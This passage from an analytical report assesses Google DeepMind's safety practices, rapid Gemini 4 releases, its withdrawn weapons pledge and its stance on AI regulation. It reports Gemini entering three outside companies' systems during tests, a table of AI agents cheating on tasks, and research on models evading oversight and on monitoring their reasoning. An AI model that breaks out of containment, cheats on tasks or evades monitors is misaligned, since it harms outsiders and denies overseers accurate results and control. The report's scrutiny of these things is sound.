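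Argon was soon out of date. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities, and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Under the framework, models count as versions of one another if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run, and a new version needs a fresh assessment only when Google judges the change important enough. When Google releases models faster, more of the safety process depends on that judgement, which outsiders usually cannot check.

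### How Gemini behaves

A company can follow its safety procedures and still have a model that behaves badly. In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents that summer.

These intrusions expose a gap in rules designed around a model's release. The companies whose systems Gemini entered were not Google's customers and had not agreed to take part in a test. The framework extends some safeguards to high-risk internal uses, but Google defines these as uses by its own staff that could lead to severe harm. A badly isolated test can cause outsiders harm that falls well below that threshold. The incidents show that Google failed to contain a model under its own supervision, which weakens the argument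 that development is safe as long as deployment is controlled. They do not show that Gemini wanted to escape, and they do not amount to a breach of the Seoul commitments.

Cheating is a more ordinary sign of misalignment. An AI agent cheats when it finds a way to appear to have done a task, or to score well on it, that the person who set the task would reject. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with results from 25 scenarios:

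| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Neon cheated about twice as often as Anthropic's model and ten times as often as OpenAI's. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was far worse. Google builds its Flash models to be fast and cheap, so they suit high-volume routine work in which nobody checks each result. The framework concentrates on the most capable models, and Google says only that it "may" check whether others need a full assessment. That focus makes sense for bioweapons, which weaker models are less able to help with, but it does little about a weaker model that regularly deceives its users.

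Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of what people ask of AI agents, and a tendency to cheat on tasks is far less serious than a threat to humanity. But Legg's proposal for safe AI depends on the AI applying good principles consistently, and a model that cheats in most of its runs does not do that. OpenAI's result suggests that a much lower rate of cheating is achievable.

### Safety research and outside grades

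Google DeepMind's research on these problems, including the April 2025 paper on technical safety, is among its better contributions. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company argued that an AI cannot secretly work against its developers on a dangerous scale unless it can get around oversight and understands its own circumstances. They built five tests of the first ability and 11 of the second, and found no worrying levels of either in the models of the time. Because they published their argument along with the tests, outsiders could challenge it, and some later wrote counter-cases to Google's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.1 of the framework uses the same two abilities to define its threshold for misalignment.

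That kind of argument no longer holds once models acquire the abilities. Developers then need some way to see what a model is doing, and its written reasoning is one of the few they have. Legg co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) with many researchers from several companies and institutes. The paper warns that this way of monitoring models is fragile, because changes in training or design could lead them to reason in ways that people can't read. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote the DeepMind Institute's September 2026 essay in favour of keeping reasoning readable. Google has a practical stake in this, since it lists monitoring such reasoning among the safeguards it could apply to risky internal uses. The essay does not bind the company, though. If a design with unreadable reasoning turned out to be much more capable, Google would have to choose between capability and readability,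 and the framework does not settle that choice in advance.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which each got a C+, and ahead of the other companies it graded. A panel of experts marked each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the category closest to the statement's subject. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral judge of companies that did not pause. The grades also predate the Argon report, which would presumably have helped Google on information sharing, and the intrusions, which would presumably have counted against it.

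### The withdrawn weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, the day version 2.0 of the framework appeared, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applities it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had made that promise in 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

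Hassabis and Manyika explained the change in a blog post, citing a global competition for leadership in AI and writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. That argument is plausible, since a democracy without access to good AI might be less able to defend itself. But because it appeals to rivalry, the same reasoning could justify dropping a safety threshold that a competitor had ignored.

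Google changed its policy openly rather than secretly breaking its pledge. In 2018, Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had also personally signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's new principles did not release them from that pledge.

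## Has Google DeepMind slowed down or backed binding rules?

Google's safety promises cover how it tests a model and what it does with the results, but not how soon it builds the next one. In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. Over the next nine weeks Google DeepMind released models much faster than before.

### Four models in seven weeks

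Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in seven weeks, between 30 September and 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Capability changed less than the number of releases suggests. Neon scored only one point above Carbon on the testing firm's general index, and its main advantage was costing about 17% less per task. The large gain came with Carbon, which scored 59 to Argon's 50, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. In four weeks, Google had gone from well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57) to slightly ahead of both.

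Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major reason for both the better models and the quicker launches. Faridi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* that he also credited it with improving the laboratory's competitive position. In practice, AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

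Kavukcuoglu's explanation for the quicker launches is hard to reconcile with Google's October safety report on Argon, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Both could be true, since the report covered only one model, and automating parts of the work might shorten a launch schedule without speeding up research as a whole. But substantially faster progress is the framework's test for its lower critical level on AI research. If he is right, the Argon result cannot substitute for results on Carbon and Neon.

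Alphabet's capital spending is also growing. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, put it at $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of operating cash flow. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, and it needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Some of the capital spending pays for data centres that serve search users and cloud customers, so the total doesn't show how much Google spends on training Gemini.

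鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, spoke about such spending at a summit in Berkeley at the start of August. Sekhon said recursive self-improvement was the core investment logic behind the whole industry's spending. He called that spending the largest scientific bet in the history of civilisation, bigger than the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project, but conceded that AI did not yet earn enough to support it. He thought AI was still far from redesigning itself independently, although models already helped design parts of other models, much as people once used steam engines to make the next generation of steam engines.

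An executive defending huge spending has an interest in making the payoff sound large. Still, if Sekhon is right, the sooner AI automates its own development, the sooner the investment pays off, and waiting will be expensive for a company that has raised money on that expectation. The DeepMind Institute's directors see a potential loss of control at that same stage.

### What Google has held back

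Google has delayed public access to its strongest models for safety reasons at least twice. It gave cyber defenders Argon 13 days early, then staged Carbon's release the same way, saying it wanted feedback and time to work on the guardrails. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November, again after 13 days. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google said it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

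A longer delay seems unrelated to safety. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and had not released it by late July. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model was not yet good enough on some coding benchmarks.

The head start helps defenders but does little about dangers that begin inside the company. Franzen reported that before the public could use Carbon, Google's teams had watched it run for days at a time, and that the head of Antigravity, Google's coding product, said staff were using it on their hardest tasks. Google does not appear to have delayed training any model for safety reasons.

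### Legg's answer to Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 12 September 2026 that the industry must slow down. He wanted companies to slow the release of frontier models, but not to pause. Legg responded within days in the Financial Times interview that accompanied the launch of the DeepMind Institute. Constantin quoted him as calling the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". According to 凤凰网's fuller account, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he said that capabilities were advancing very, very fast and that the parties still needed to discuss how a slowdown would work.

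Legg endorsed a discussion of slowing down rather than a policy, and in neither account did he say that Google should go first or that any particular model should wait. Still, few senior people at competing AI companies welcome a rival's suggestion to slow down, and his answer is consistent with the fear of an arms race he had expressed in 2011.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a more specific complaint in an essay on readable reasoning, published by the institute he edits. They saw a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition could weaken a company's incentive to keep its models' reasoning readable and that regulation could help. They did not ask for a halt, because they believed developers could build transparency into more capable models. Both work at Google, so a rival's model was an easier example for them to choose.

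The DeepMind Institute's other early essays are less about pace. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for managing economic disruption, and Stephen Cave proposes a humble utopianism. Curi reported that the institute's directors expect contributors from Google and elsewhere to disagree and to change their minds. The institute calls its pieces "conversation starters", and none is Google's official view, so an essay there is evidence of what Legg thinks is worth discussing but not of what Google will do.

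Anthropic, meanwhile, acted on its chief executive's advice. On 30 November, the day after Kavukcuoglu's interview appeared, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

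### Hassabis's plan for testing models

Demis Hassabis described his own conditions for a slowdown in July 2026, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. A month earlier, in a conversation published by Stanford GSB (2026), he had worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. He then wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that people could solve the technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time, which they were not currently doing.

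Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States set up an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and that polices them under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding. He told Axios in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

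The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had published the weights. Less capable models would be exempt. The body's staff would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, and could look for deception and attempts to get around guardrails. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. At first the companies would help design the tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

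Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories. Hassabis therefore supports a binding rule, but only at a later stage, and he has given no date for it.

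The plan won quick support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, noted that Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model.

Critics thought the proposal was too weak. Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but, in Kahn's account, said it needed a precise timetable for becoming mandatory. He also wanted independent audits. Others doubted the FINRA model. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A body that depends on AI companies for money could be just as lenient with them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*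 (2026) reported the fear that complicated rules would entrench large companies, which can afford the lawyers and security staff that start-ups lack.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. This is only partly right, because under the mandatory version a model that failed the test could not be sold in the United States, and the body could organise a slowdown. But release triggers the test, so a company could still use a dangerous model internally, including to help build the next one. Google's staged launches have the same gap. The plan is also milder than Amodei's alternative, a federal agency that from its first day could block a release.

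### Google's record on actual laws

Hassabis's essay, now on the DeepMind Institute's site, does not commit Google. The company's dealings with legislators are better evidence of its position.

Google has accepted European rules while complaining about them. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet those duties. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks, including loss of control, and report to the EU's AI Office. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Google would sign the code, though it could have refused, as Meta did. He also warned that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe. His main concerns were departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade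 secrets.

In the United States, Google has been less willing to accept rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In March 2025, Google explained its general objections to such laws in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan. It wanted a single federal framework for frontier models instead of a patchwork of state laws, and argued that the businesses deploying a model are often better placed than its developer to understand the risks of a particular use. That argument is reasonable for a hospital's choice of software, but much less so for a model that can help make a weapon, because the developer is the one who can test for that ability and restrict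 it.

California's next attempt, SB 53, was milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Google did not. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps to fund, lobbied against both California bills. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after negotiating changes, imposes similar duties. Again, the industry's public opposition came mainly from trade groups and investors, and Google took no prominent position. A trade group's campaign is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own letter, because members may disagree with the group, but companies that support a law can say so publicly, as Anthropic did.

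Google asked for a national framework that would override state AI laws. In 2025 INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members included Google, lobbied for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Congress was considering the moratorium without any comparable federal law to replace those rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. One national standard could be better than 50 different ones, and Hassabis's plan would supply one. But overriding state laws before that standard exists would leave American developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

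### What a company can do alone

Google has a serious argument for not slowing down alone. A company that pauses loses revenue, researchers and influence over the rules, while less careful rivals carry on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Even an agreement among all the American laboratories might not be enough, because in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly equalled the best American models.

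The argument is weaker for Google than for a company far in front. Neon ranked third on the day of its release, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a pause would have left Google further behind rather than given another company the lead. That would have hurt Google's business and perhaps reduced its influence, but it would not obviously have made the public less safe.

Google could also take steps well short of stopping. It could copy Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. That would give its safety staff time with the model before it began speeding up work on its successor. Google could submit every frontier model for outside testing 30 days before release, without waiting for Hassabis's standards body to exist. It could also endorse a law that binds its competitors too, which would answer the objection about acting alone.

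Google could promise to delay its next large training run if named rivals do the same and outsiders can verify it. This would require even less of Google, because it would give up nothing until the others accepted. Hassabis has come close to this, but in his essay the laboratories would slow down only "if deemed necessary", and he did not specify what evidence would justify slowing down.
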